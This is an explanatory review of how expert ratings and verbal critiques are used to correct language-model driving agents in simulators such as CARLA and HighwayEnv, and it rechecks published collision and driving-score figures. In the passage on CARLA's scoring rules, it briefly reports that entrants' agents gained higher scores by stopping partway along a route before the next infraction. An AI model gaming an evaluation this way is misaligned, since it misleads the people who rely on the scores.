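# Expert ratings and verbal critiques as feedback for driving agents built on language models

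## How people correct driving agents built on language models

A driving agent is a system that makes driving decisions, such as when to change lanes, how fast to enter a bend and whether to wait for an oncoming car. Engineers usually divide the work among several programs. One detects the road and traffic, another plans a path, and a controller works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. Around 2023, research groups began to add large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. A language model can take in a description of the traffic, a rule of the road and a passenger's complaint, all as text. People can therefore tell the agent what was wrong with a drive, in addition to rating it as they could with any automated car.

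### What the language model does

Suppose a car turns left at a junction at 30 km/h and the passenger thinks that is too fast. How the language model contributed to this mistake depends on what it does in the agent.

In many driving agents, the language model chooses the manoeuvre. A program turns the sensor readings into sentences, such as "A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead" (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *LLM4AD*). The model then chooses from a short menu, and conventional software carries out the choice. In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026), the model chooses LEFT, RIGHT or KEEP, plus a driving style that the software converts into a target speed. If such an agent turns too fast, the model has probably chosen too brisk a style.

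Other agents have the model write a program. The model receives a list of ready-made driving functions (check for a car in front, look up the speed limit, stop, proceed) and combines them in a few lines of Python, so the speed of the left turn is a number in the code. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) built an agent of this type with GPT-4 in *Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models*.

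The model can also write a reward function, the formula that scores each step of driving, without running in the car at all. A separate policy, a rule or network that maps a traffic situation to an action, then learns by trial and error in a simulator to collect as much reward as it can. GPT-4 wrote and revised such formulas in *REvolve* (2024). With this approach, a hasty left turn suggests that the formula rewards speed too heavily.

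Language models rarely steer the car directly, partly because they take too long to respond. In Cui and colleagues' tests on a real car, GPT-4 took roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to answer, and GPT-4o took roughly 4.8 to 5.8 seconds. One test was a turn with a radius of 23.89 m at 30 km/h. At that speed, a car covers a quarter circle of that radius, about 37.5 m, in 4.5 seconds. GPT-4o took 5.23 seconds on average in that test, so its advice to slow down would have reached the car after the turn was over.

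Newer models are faster, though many are still slow for a control loop. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, found that older driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while four models that combine vision, language and action took 513 to 4,067. When they gave one leading model in a simulator a deadline shorter than its delay, it collided on 80 to 90% of routes. Much of the remaining delay comes from generating text. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a faster model that plans a path in 83 milliseconds on a real vehicle without generating any text. Generating an explanation of 166 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.5 seconds, even on a data-centre processor.

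The other reason has to do with numbers. Language models are trained on plenty of text about driving, but not on the commands sent to a car's actuators. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) uses this point to argue for letting them adjust reward functions and constraints instead. Cui and colleagues report a failure in which another car was standing still 6.8 m ahead. The generated program would stop only for a stationary car less than 5 m away, so the agent's car set off towards the speed limit. They blame the delay, because the model cannot reason afresh at every instant, but the 5 m threshold seems at least as important a cause.

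Most designs therefore leave the slow, coarse decisions to the model and the fast, numerical ones to a conventional controller. The main exceptions are models that plan a path directly, and even then a controller commonly turns the path into steering.

### Ratings, sentences and hands on the wheel

The survey *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes people as "tutors" who give driving agents two kinds of feedback. Quantitative feedback is typically "binary evaluations or ratings", and qualitative feedback consists of suggestions in language. For example, a passenger can give quantitative feedback on a left turn by pressing "not satisfied" or rating it 4 out of 10, and qualitative feedback, or a critique, by saying "you took that left turn too fast". Several systems collect both kinds.

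The survey distinguishes this tutoring from a "partnership paradigm", in which the agent adapts to the preferences of the person on board. It classifies Talk2Drive, a system that Cui and colleagues tested on a real car, as partnership. That distinction does not hold up well, because Talk2Drive stores remarks such as "A little bit too fast", which is a critique in the ordinary sense.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two drives or two planned paths and picks the better one. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey that ranges beyond driving, groups such rankings with yes-or-no verdicts and scores, and they count as quantitative feedback here too. A takeover, when a human driver takes control from the automated system, does not fit neatly into either kind of feedback. It is a verdict because the driver would not let the car go on, but it is also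 a demonstration if the car records what the driver does next. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a driving system that learns from such interventions.

The information in each form of feedback can be measured in bits. An answer chosen from *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit, as does a choice between two drives. A score with ten levels carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Feedback reaches these limits only if people use all the answers equally often. A passenger who is satisfied with nine drives out of ten supplies about 0.47 bits per verdict. Raters who only give scores from 6 to 9 supply at most 2 bits per score, because they use only four of the ten levels.

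Scores and comparisons do not include the rater's reasons. A 4 out of 10 for a left turn could reflect the car's speed, late braking, a wide path, or a cyclist the passenger saw and the car did not respond to. If the score covers ten minutes of driving, engineers cannot even tell that the turn was the problem. If they do know that the problem is speed, finding the right one among the sixteen whole-number speeds from 15 to 30 km/h takes 4 bits of information, which requires at least four well-chosen comparisons from a perfectly consistent rater. Usually they do not know the cause, so they must vary braking and path as well as speed.

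A passenger who says "You took that left turn too fast" identifies where the fault occurred, what it was, and which way to correct it. *Feedback-Guided Autonomous Driving* starts from the advantage that a human teacher can tell a learner which part of an attempt went wrong and why. But such a comment usually doesn't specify how much to change. Slowing from 30 to 25 km/h and slowing from 30 to 15 km/h both address the complaint, but the first reduces sideways acceleration by about 31% and the second by 75%, because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed. The comment also leaves its scope open, since the passenger may have meant this junction, all left turns, or only left turns in the rain. The language model has to infer both the size of the change and its scope, and it can guess wrong.

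By contrast, a recorded takeover shows the size of the driver's correction, such as braking to 19 km/h, but not the reason for it.

Critiques also take raters longer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of human feedback for language models in general, reports that people need about three times as long to write language feedback as to state a preference. In the time it takes to write one sentence, a rater could choose the better option in about three pairs, which gives at most one bit of information per pair. A sentence that identifies one fault among dozens gives more information than those three choices combined, provided the model interprets it correctly. But researchers can average ratings and measure how much the raters disagree, which they can't do directly with sentences, and a comparison in bits leaves out this advantage.

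### Where the correction ends up

Feedback improves nothing until it changes some part of the agent. There are five parts it can change, and the costs differ enormously.

The easiest way to correct a driving agent built on a language model is to edit its prompt, the text the model receives with every request. An engineer adds "enter left turns more slowly", and the model takes it into account in its next answer, without further training. But the model has to process the added line again with every request, it can only take in a limited amount of text, and a rule written for one junction applies at all of them.

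A stored memory is more selective. Cui and colleagues save the passenger's command, the car's action and the passenger's later remark in a separate profile for each user. One of their two systems looks up only the records that resemble the current situation. Storing records takes very few resources, so the weak point is the lookup, because an irrelevant record can mislead the model. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also object that such memories depend on explicit feedback and describe a person's wishes without capturing how that person habitually drives.

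When feedback is used to correct driving code, the model rewrites the program, perhaps changing a value from 30 to 20. A person can read the changed line, which is useful because driving errors can kill people. Ma and colleagues save the programs that pass so they can be reused. Correcting code this way mostly takes human time, since someone has to watch the new drive, comment again if it is still wrong, and notice if the rewrite has broken something else.

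A change to the reward function is slower. The model might add a penalty for sideways acceleration above some limit, but the policy has to practise again under the new formula before anyone can see what the comment achieved. *REvolve* repeats this cycle over many candidate formulas. *DriveMind* (2025) raises the further risk that the model writes reward code that is invalid, or that fits the test drives too closely. *Drive My Way* leaves the formula's structure alone and changes its settings. Its reward is a weighted sum,

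R = w_s · R_safety + w_e · R_efficiency + w_c · R_comfort,

and language models such as GPT-5 infer the three weights, along with a preferred speed and limits on acceleration, from an instruction about driving style and a description of the scene. Under this scheme the complaint about the left turn would raise w_c and lower the preferred speed.

The last thing people can correct is the network's weights, the numbers inside the model. Cui and colleagues retrained a model of 8 billion parameters in about five hours on four data-centre processors, which is not much computing. The more demanding requirement was the 10,000 pairs of images and instructions, each labelled with the right action. A single remark about one turn adds very little to a dataset of that size. Nobody can tell what retraining changed by reading the weights, so the model needs testing. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model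 that improved on recorded data, but withheld it after a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what happens next.

Preference optimisation is a common way to train a model on raters' comparisons. Its methods use pairs of outputs in which a rater has marked one as better, and make the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred one and less likely to produce outputs like the other. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a version in which a separate reward model first learns to predict the raters' choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers a path with reward *a* to one with reward *b* is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. A single comparison does not show how serious a fault is, so the reward model estimates this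 from the share of raters who object to it. The language model is then trained to earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. *VL-DPO* (2026) applies preference optimisation to driving.

### Simulators and the driving score

Most of this work happens in simulators, where mistakes injure no one. AirSim, which Microsoft released in 2017, simulates drones and cars in scenes built on a game engine, and *REvolve* trained its driving policies there. CARLA, an open-source simulator of road traffic, is the more common choice for comparing agents because it has a public leaderboard. For the leaderboard, each agent drives fixed routes through towns, suburbs, countryside and freeways, in varying weather, and faces difficulties such as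 merging traffic and pedestrians.

The CARLA Leaderboard's main measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route that the agent completes multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the version used to score Ma and colleagues' results, the penalties multiply. Running a red light multiplies the score by 0.70 and running a stop sign by 0.80, so an agent that finishes its route but does each once scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 56. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* add the penalties instead, so the same drive scores 100 / (1 + 0.40 + 0.25), or about 61. CARLA's maintainers made the change in March 2025 because entrants had found that an agent could score higher by stopping partway, before the next infraction. They advise against comparing scores from version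 2.1 with those from 2.0.

Neither formula has a term for comfort. An agent loses no points for our passenger's left turn if the car stays on the road, hits nothing and breaks no traffic rule. It could therefore respond perfectly to the complaint and gain nothing on the leaderboard. It could even lose a little, since version 2.1 penalises cars that drive much slower than nearby traffic. Cui and colleagues also use the name "driving score" for their road tests, but their score is a weighted sum that includes comfort.

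The systems of 2023 and 2024 ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models of that generation, so their absolute scores are outdated, but their ways of using feedback are less so. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) retrains a driving model on expert takeovers and adds language about the moments before each takeover. *Drive My Way* still turns words into rewards. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model still revises driving code for CARLA one change at a time, but a numerical score prompts each revision, whereas Ma and colleagues used a driver's comment. Critiques are also still studied outside driving. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model on written comments from a stronger language model acting as the expert.

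## Expert advice written into the prompt: the vehicle Co-Pilot and SurrealDriver

Feedback can change five parts of a driving agent, and the prompt is the easiest of them to change. In 2023, two research groups tried to add expert knowledge to an agent through its prompt, without changing the language model's weights.

### A language model that picks the controller

In *ChatGPT as Your Vehicle Co-Pilot*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) put a language model between the person in a car and the software that drives it. The person says what they want, and the Co-Pilot adjusts how the car drives to match. The exchange follows a set workflow, and a memory organises the information each task needs.

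They tested the Co-Pilot in simulation on two tasks. One was path tracking, or keeping the car on a planned path. Engineers can choose from several controllers for this task. For example, pure pursuit works mainly from the geometry of the car's motion, while model predictive control handles complex situations better, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving*. The Co-Pilot selects a controller that fits the person's wishes.

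The other task is trajectory planning, in which the model writes the car's path as a list of coordinates. This looks riskier than choosing a controller, because a wrong coordinate sends the car to the wrong place, while a poor choice of controller still leaves the car under a working controller.

The group improved the Co-Pilot with a method they named Expert-Oriented Black-box Tuning. The method puts the experts' knowledge into the input of the language model, the "black box", without retraining the model.

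Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the Co-Pilot can accomplish most of the tasks using language alone, "although it is not flawless". This conclusion covers the whole system and does not quantify what the experts' tuning contributed. In the 2024 survey, which shares several authors with the Co-Pilot paper, Zhu and colleagues are cautious about the first task in particular. They rated how well language models address ten open problems in automated driving. Only one, adapting controllers to different requirements, received the lowest of their three ratings, which means that language models may help without solving the key difficulty.

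### From interviews to examples

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2023) designed *SurrealDriver* for a different purpose, to simulate drivers that behave like people so that engineers could test automated cars in more realistic traffic. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented a revised version at IROS, a robotics conference. The group considered it too expensive to train a language model on human demonstrations and feedback by trial and error, so they looked for human knowledge that would fit into a prompt.

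SurrealDriver began with 24 drivers. Ten were experts aged 35 to 48, with 12 to 28 years of experience, and 14 were novices aged 20 to 25, with one to four years. Each drove a 5.7 km city route that covered 13 driving conditions, while cameras and eye-tracking glasses recorded the drive. Because questioning people while they drove would have been unsafe, the researchers interviewed each driver afterwards for 1.5 to 2 hours. The drivers watched their recordings and explained the decision behind each action.

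The experts often explained themselves in rules. One looked both ways before every turn and then checked again: "Basically, I look twice." Another described joining a main road by looking in the left mirror, judging the speed of the car behind, and going if it was slow. "If the speed is fast," the expert said, "I can pause and wait."

Rules like these are easy to write into a prompt, but they may not capture what makes someone an expert. Zhu and colleagues suspect that nobody yet has a method for summarising some of the knowledge that the best driving requires, such as experienced drivers' intuitive judgements in critical situations. Jin and colleagues are more optimistic. They think experts drive well partly by continually working out rules and patterns from experience. The interviews cannot settle this disagreement because they collect only what drivers can put into words. A driver watching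 a video may also give a reason that did not influence their driving at the time.

The researchers next rewrote parts of the interviews as examples with three components: the situation, the reasoning and the action. The advice about joining a main road might become something like this:

- **Situation:** the car is waiting to enter a main road, and another car is approaching fast from behind on the left.
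- **Reasoning:** the other car will arrive before this one has picked up speed.
- **Action:** stop and wait.

Jin and colleagues arranged the examples as comparisons. For the same road situation, the prompt presented what an expert did as a "good example" and what a novice did as a "bad example". They describe three such comparisons. The interviews must have lasted between 36 and 48 hours in total, so the researchers gave the model a tiny, selected part of what the drivers said.

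They also equated "expert" with "good", which is not always a safe assumption. One expert recommended keeping about 10 m behind the car in front where the speed limit is 40, and about 20 m where it is 60. The English translation mixes up its units, but if both speeds are in km/h, the gaps are 0.9 and 1.2 seconds. Driving instructors commonly recommend two seconds, so an agent that took this spacing as a good example would learn to follow more closely than they advise.

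### How the CoachAgent writes a guideline

GPT-4 has two roles in SurrealDriver. In one of these, as the DriverAgent, it receives a description of the traffic and chooses one of seven actions, such as stopping, speeding up or changing to the left lane. Each time, it records the situation, its reasoning and the action, the same three components as in the examples.

GPT-4, acting as the CoachAgent, reviews those records against the comparisons between experts and novices, which are included in its prompt. It labels the driving good or bad, gives a reason, and writes a guideline for future driving. Each guideline is added to the text that the DriverAgent receives, so guidelines accumulate as the agent drives. Each review produces quantitative feedback (the label) and qualitative feedback (the guideline). Neither comes directly from a human expert, because the drivers described their own driving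 and did not review the agent's.

In one test, the CoachAgent labelled the driving "Bad" because the car stopped too often, and it wrote the guideline "Maintain a consistent and safe speed."

The car may have stopped so often because of the safety rules elsewhere in the prompt. Jin and colleagues had given the DriverAgent both mandatory and advisory rules, and one mandatory rule was to stop, whatever the speed, if a vehicle or pedestrian came within 10 m. City traffic often moves closer together than that. The expert who keeps about 10 m behind the car in front at 40 km/h would constantly be close to triggering the rule. If the rule did cause the stops, the CoachAgent was partly correcting something the engineers had written.

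The safety rules and the guidelines can also conflict. As evidence that the guidelines work, Jin and colleagues describe a later moment when the agent was about 5 m behind a slower vehicle and changed lanes, although the mandatory rule required it to stop. Elsewhere, to show why the rules are necessary, they describe the agent without safety rules changing lanes 5 m behind a vehicle and hitting it. The lane change made with the guidelines may well have been the better choice, because the next lane was clear. But it shows that a model given both a rule and a guideline can follow the guideline even when the prompt calls the rule "mandatory".

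A growing collection of guidelines also creates a practical problem. Jin and colleagues often reached OpenAI's usage limits for GPT-4, especially as the inputs and outputs grew longer.

### The collision figures

The group tested four versions of the agent in the CARLA simulator. The first had only the basic instructions, the second added the safety rules, the third added a short-term memory of the agent's last few decisions, and the full system added the CoachAgent's guidelines. The memory helps the agent combine simple actions into a longer manoeuvre. In one case, the agent changed lanes behind a slow car and then, with the lane change in its memory, accelerated to overtake.

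All four versions drove the same model of car through one simulated town, from a fixed starting point to random destinations. The researchers made the surrounding cars and pedestrians more erratic, with abrupt lane changes and red-light violations, to make differences between the versions easier to see. They also slowed the simulation because GPT-4 took several seconds to make each decision.

Jin and colleagues give collision rates per metre and per second. The table shows these rates in larger units, with two added columns calculated from the same figures.

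| Version | Collisions per km | Collisions per minute | Fall in collisions per km from the row above | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 14.54 | 2.48 | – | 10.2 km/h |
| Safety rules | 9.23 | 1.42 | 36% | 9.2 km/h |
| Safety rules and memory | 5.05 | 0.57 | 45% | 6.8 km/h |
| Full system, with guidelines | 2.76 | 0.31 | 45% | 6.7 km/h |

Jin and colleagues report that the full system had 81% fewer collisions per kilometre than the bare agent. It still hit something every 363 m on average, though the traffic was unusually hostile.

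The revised SurrealDriver paper attributes the 81% to "incorporating expert demonstration data", which overstates the drivers' contribution. The engineers wrote the safety rules, and the memory holds the agent's own recent decisions. Only the guidelines draw on the interviews, so only the last step in the table can measure what the drivers contributed.

Jin and colleagues report an 83% reduction for that last step, but a fall from 5.05 to 2.76 is a 45% reduction. They seem to have divided the difference, 2.29, by the new rate instead of the old one. The same error affects their figures for the other two steps. They report 57% for the safety rules and 83% for the memory, where the table gives 36% and 45%.

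A 45% reduction would still be valuable, and the speeds offer some support for it. The agent slowed from 10.2 to 6.8 km/h as it gained the safety rules and the memory, so slower driving may explain some of those earlier improvements. The guidelines hardly changed the average speed, so any reduction in collisions they produced did not come just from slower driving.

A more serious worry is that the improvement from the guidelines could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues publish collision rates without counts, but the counts can be estimated from the running time they give for each test. If they slowed the simulation by the same factor throughout, the four versions had collisions in the ratio 9 : 10 : 7 : 10, so the smallest possible counts are 9, 10, 7 and 10, over about 6.7 km of driving in total. With so few collisions, an improvement at least this large would appear about one time in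 six even if the guidelines had no effect. Three times as many collisions would fit the published rates equally well, and the chance would then be about one in forty. The difference between the bare agent and the full system is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it in either case.

### Whether the driving looked human

Jin and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the driving, because fewer collisions do not make a simulated driver realistic. They invited 24 licensed drivers who had not taken part in the interviews to serve as held-out raters, people who judge the finished agent but gave none of the feedback that shaped it. In an online survey, each rater watched four videos of about 30 seconds, one for each version, in random order, and rated how closely the simulated driver behaved like a human on a scale from 1 to 5.

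The ratings differed significantly among the four versions (p = 0.01, meaning that equally human-looking versions would produce differences this large about 1% of the time). When Jin and colleagues compared the versions in pairs, the only significant difference they report is between the full system and the bare agent (p = 0.009), with the full system scoring 50% higher. They report no significant difference between the full system and the version that lacked only the guidelines, so the ratings don't clearly show that the interviews made the driving look more human.

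Even the one significant difference is less certain than it appears. Four versions make six possible pairs, and each extra comparison makes a chance finding more likely. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. The revised paper attributes the p-value of 0.009 to a Bonferroni test, but the 2023 version attributes the same value to an LSD test, which makes no such correction. If the 2023 version is right, the corrected value is 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

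There was also only one half-minute video of each version. Each version drove long enough to produce many such clips, and an unusually smooth or clumsy one could have decided its rating. Showing raters several videos of each version would have helped with this problem, which recruiting more raters would not have solved.

### Which part of the advice mattered

Even if the guidelines did cut collisions by 45%, it would be unclear why, because the CoachAgent combines several things that the experiment never tests separately. For example, it gives a verdict and advice together. Testing an agent given only "good" or "bad" would have shown how much the advice added.

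An even more useful test would have been to run the CoachAgent without human examples. GPT-4 had learned a great deal about driving from its training text, and could probably have produced advice like "Maintain a consistent and safe speed" without the 24 interviews. If a coach with no examples had reduced collisions by as much, the benefit would have come from having GPT-4 review its own driving.

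The contrast between experts and novices has the same problem. Every comparison in the CoachAgent's prompt treated the expert as right, so no result shows that the experts' knowledge was better than the novices'. The two groups also differed in more than skill. The youngest expert was about ten years older than the oldest novice, and the researchers recruited experts through a professional job platform and novices through social media. If they had swapped the labels, so that the prompt presented the novices' driving as good, a rise in collisions would have been decent evidence that the expertise mattered. The published summary of the Co-Pilot's results does not separate verdicts from advice, or experts from novices, either.

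Some of the same researchers later studied differences in driving style rather than how good the driving was. In *Driving Style Alignment for LLM-powered Driver Agent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected another natural-language dataset on how people drive, and used demonstrations and feedback to bring agents closer to human driving styles.

The newer *PersonaDrive* (2026) uses recordings of driving instead of explanations given afterwards. Fifteen people drove a total of 55 routes in a simulator connected to CARLA. Each person drove their own routes three times in random order, following a different instruction about how to drive each time. Because the same people produced all the styles, differences in age or experience cannot explain why the styles differ, as they could in SurrealDriver. The agent also looks up two recorded demonstrations that suit the moment, whereas the CoachAgent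 uses the same few comparisons on every road. The lookup excludes recordings from the test routes, so the agent cannot succeed by copying a person who has already driven the same road.

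## Spoken corrections turned into driving code

In *Learning Autonomous Driving Tasks via Human Feedbacks with Large Language Models*, experienced drivers commented on what the agent had just done in CARLA, and GPT-4 used their comments to rewrite the program that had driven the car. The drivers who contributed to SurrealDriver explained their own driving but did not review the agent's.

### The loop

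A drive starts with an instruction, such as "Take a left at the next light." Software adds a description of the scene: the light is red and 5.52 m ahead, the car is moving at 7 m/s, and there are no obstacles. GPT-4 receives the list of driving functions and some rules about the code. For example, it must not copy a number from the scene description into the program, because the number may be out of date by the time the line runs.

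GPT-4 writes out the planned steps and then writes one Python function. The function is a generator, which can pause while the driving software carries out an action and then resume where it stopped. A few lines of code, written once, can therefore guide the car through a whole manoeuvre.

If the person is dissatisfied after the drive, they say what was wrong, and the system sends the complaint and the old code to GPT-4. GPT-4 explains why the code was unsatisfactory and writes a new version, and the car drives again. Once the person is satisfied, the system stores the program in a database. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For later instructions, the system looks up the three stored programs that match best and adds them to GPT-4's prompt.

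The agent saves a program to its database only if the driver rates it as satisfactory. If the driver is not satisfied, GPT-4 uses the driver's comments to revise the program, since the rating alone doesn't indicate what to change.

One weakness is that the passenger judges a program on a single drive, but the database stores it for use on many. The first program in the published example checks the light once, stops if it is red, and then announces that it is green without checking again. Whether the car waits for the light to change depends on how the stop function works. A passenger who reached the junction on green would approve the program whether or not it waits at red lights.

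### A complaint about turning speed

That first program took the left turn at the speed limit. The passenger commented, "You should have slowed down a little bit while making turns," and GPT-4 reduced the turning speed to 90% of the limit. After the next comment, "The turning speed was too fast," GPT-4 reduced it to 70% of the limit. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, these changes lowered the target speed from 50 to 45 and then to 35 km/h.

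Both comments gave the direction of the change, but GPT-4 had to guess the size. It interpreted "a little bit" as 10 percentage points, which was reasonable but too little for this passenger, and then took off another 20. Even the second reduction may have been too small, since a car taking a turn with a 20 m radius at 35 km/h has a sideways acceleration of 4.7 m/s², nearly half that of gravity. The example ends before the passenger responds to 70%, but a third complaint would not be surprising.

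GPT-4 also had no instruction about what the turning speed should depend on, so it used the speed limit, which it could look up with a ready-made function. But a comfortable turning speed depends mostly on how tight the turn is. On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, the corrected program would aim to turn left at 56 km/h. Another comment could fix this, but only after someone had experienced such a turn.

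### What the scores show

The CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 has 50 training routes and 26 test routes. Drivers gave feedback on the training routes until the database held 50 programs, and the agent then drove the test routes. Ma and colleagues compared the agent with GPT-4 given no examples, and with GPT-4 given the same three examples every time, which a programmer had written and tested on the training routes.

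They also included scores for Roach and TCP, two "experts", meaning programs that receive perfect information about the scene. Both learned to drive by reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

| Agent | Driving score | Route completed | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.0 | 48.7% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, three fixed examples | 17.3 | 65.3% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, 50 programs learned from feedback | 65.4 | 95.1% | 0.68 |
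| Roach | 63.4 | 100.0% | 0.63 |
| TCP | 68.1 | 95.8% | 0.71 |

Cui and colleagues report the same results and explain that each figure is an average over the test routes, so the driving score differs slightly from the product of the other two columns.

Without examples, GPT-4 drove so badly that its average penalty factor rounded to 0.00. An agent whose only offence was running red lights would have to run 15 of them on a route to score that low. With the 50 programs, the average factor was close to the penalty for running one red light. That is a large improvement for a method that never changes the model's weights, but it is still poor driving, since the leaderboard's routes average little more than 2 km.

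Ma and colleagues conclude that their agent performs as well as the reinforcement-learning experts, which is reasonable if they mean about equally well. Its 2-point lead over Roach is not strong evidence that it drives better, because running one red light on each of two otherwise perfect test routes would lower an agent's average by 2.3 points.

They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because their agent had to follow directions like "turn right at the next light" while the experts followed a list of coordinates. But their agent also had an advantage, because engineers had already written the functions that checked the lights, changed lanes and planned a turn, and GPT-4 only had to combine them sensibly. All three agents received perfect information about the scene, so the scores don't show how well any of them would drive using cameras.

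The more important comparison for judging the value of feedback is between 17.3 and 65.4. Both versions of the agent had three example programs in the prompt. One always had the same three, while the other had the three most relevant from a database of 50, so much of the improvement could come from a suitable example for each manoeuvre. To test this, Ma and colleagues would have needed another 50 programs, written by a programmer who had received no feedback from drivers.

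Another part of the improvement may come from GPT-4 copying function calls that work, which has little to do with anyone's opinion of the driving. The database was built partly because language models sometimes call functions that do not exist. A program that has completed a drive to someone's satisfaction probably calls real functions correctly.

Ma and colleagues did not test verdicts without comments either. Drivers could have rejected programs without explanation until GPT-4 happened to write a good one, and the database would still have filled up eventually. Comments probably made this faster, but the paper does not report how many drives or comments the 50 programs took, so there is no way to estimate how much faster.

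### The car that was standing still

Ma and colleagues blame most of the remaining failures on GPT-4's slowness. Their example is the program with the 5 m threshold, which set off towards a stationary car 6.8 m ahead.

However, a program can recheck the road without calling GPT-4. This one checked once for a car in front and then drove off. If it had repeated the check in a loop, it would have detected the car again after 1.8 m, when the gap had shrunk to 5 m. Accelerating at 3 m/s², it would have been travelling at about 12 km/h by then and could have stopped within about a metre. This assumes that the distances are measured from bumper to bumper, but either way, adding a loop would have helped more than using a faster language model.

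A driver who saw this collision could easily give an accurate critique, such as "You drove into the car in front," but would have no reason to know that the code has two faults, a short threshold and a check that runs only once. GPT-4 could raise the threshold to 10 m and the next drive would satisfy the driver, but the program would still fail if a car ahead stopped later.

Cui and colleagues conclude more broadly from the collisions that language models should not directly control a car's safety-critical functions. They were writing about models from 2023 and 2024. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) gave four general-purpose models direct control of the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla. The car had to follow a 127 m course marked by cones, at no more than 12.6 km/h, and it could keep moving while the model generated its response. GPT-6 Astra reached the finish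 on its second attempt, after nearly five minutes. The best of the other three models got 45% of the way. So direct control is now possible in an empty car park, though delay was still among the causes of failure.

*DrivingBench* required four models to reflect on what had gone wrong after each failed attempt. Two improved substantially over their attempts. The other two diagnosed their mistakes accurately but drove much as before, so an accurate critique does not guarantee better driving, even when the model wrote it itself.

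### Mistaken feedback

People can also be wrong about what good driving is. Ma and colleagues found that users sometimes gave incorrect feedback that could endanger other road users, so they limit their conclusions to simulation. They don't report how often users did this or give an example.

A mistaken approval probably does more harm than a mistaken complaint. Suppose a passenger complains that the car waited too long before turning across traffic, when the wait was necessary. GPT-4 may then write a program that waits less, but the database stores that program only if someone approves it. If someone approves it by mistake, it becomes an example for future programs, and Ma and colleagues describe no step for removing it.

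Approvals also reflect both driving skill and personal taste. Ma and colleagues consider it a benefit that the database stores personal preferences, but they warn that feedback from a limited group can skew the agent. The database cannot distinguish a program approved for handling a junction correctly from one approved because the person enjoys hard acceleration.

One protection is to build safety checks into the driving functions, so that they block any dangerous command from the program. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) took this approach in an earlier system that also wrote driving code. Its agents had fewer ways to cause a crash, but some still crashed.

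Giving feedback also takes people a lot of time, so the CARLA group suggests that a second language model could eventually debug the code instead. *RefineDrive* (2026) does without human feedback by training a driving model on examples that combine a path on which the model failed, a diagnosis based on simulator data, and a safe alternative path. The model learns to write out the diagnosis and the safe path during training, but on a new drive it plans its path directly. Simulator data can be used to diagnose a collision, but it would be much harder to tell from that data that a passenger found a turn too fast.

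### The same method with weaker models

*LaMPilot* tested human feedback on five language models, which shows how much the method depends on the model. Its tasks, set in a simple simulator called HighwayEnv, were shorter than CARLA's routes. In each scene, the agent had 60 seconds to carry out one instruction, such as overtaking the car in front. Each model practised on 100 random scenes from outside the test set, while a person commented on its programs and approved the good ones for storage.

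The *LaMPilot* driving score is unrelated to CARLA's metric of the same name. It averages marks for safety margins, steady speed and quickness over the successful drives, multiplies the average by the share of tasks completed, and subtracts 5 points for every percentage point in the collision rate. A licensed driver using a keyboard scored 84.6 and completed 98% of the tasks. The table gives each model's score, with its completion rate in brackets.

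| Model | No examples | Three fixed examples | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.3 (20.4%) | 39.6 (63.3%) | 21.4 (32.7%) |
| PaLM 2 | 12.8 (35.7%) | 36.6 (71.4%) | 35.6 (45.5%) |
| ChatGPT | 27.8 (40.8%) | 41.2 (83.7%) | 54.2 (80.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 28.5 (72.4%) | 55.9 (84.7%) | 64.0 (92.7%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1 (74.5%) | 52.6 (80.6%) | 60.5 (87.3%) |

Ma and colleagues emphasise GPT-4's score of 64.0, the highest of any language model. This is 8.1 points higher than with three fixed examples, but the gain may be smaller, because the published formula gives about 61 when applied to GPT-4's published marks, completion rate and collision rate.

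The two conditions may not have used the same test scenes, either. The percentages in the first two columns all fit a test of 98 scenes, and those in the last column fit 110. If those counts are right, GPT-4 completed 83 of 98 tasks with fixed examples and 102 of 110 with feedback. A difference that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

ChatGPT's gain of 13 points is even less reliable. It completed slightly fewer tasks with feedback than with the fixed examples, and its score rose because its collision rate fell from 4.1% to 0.9%. On the same assumption about the number of scenes, collisions fell from four to one.

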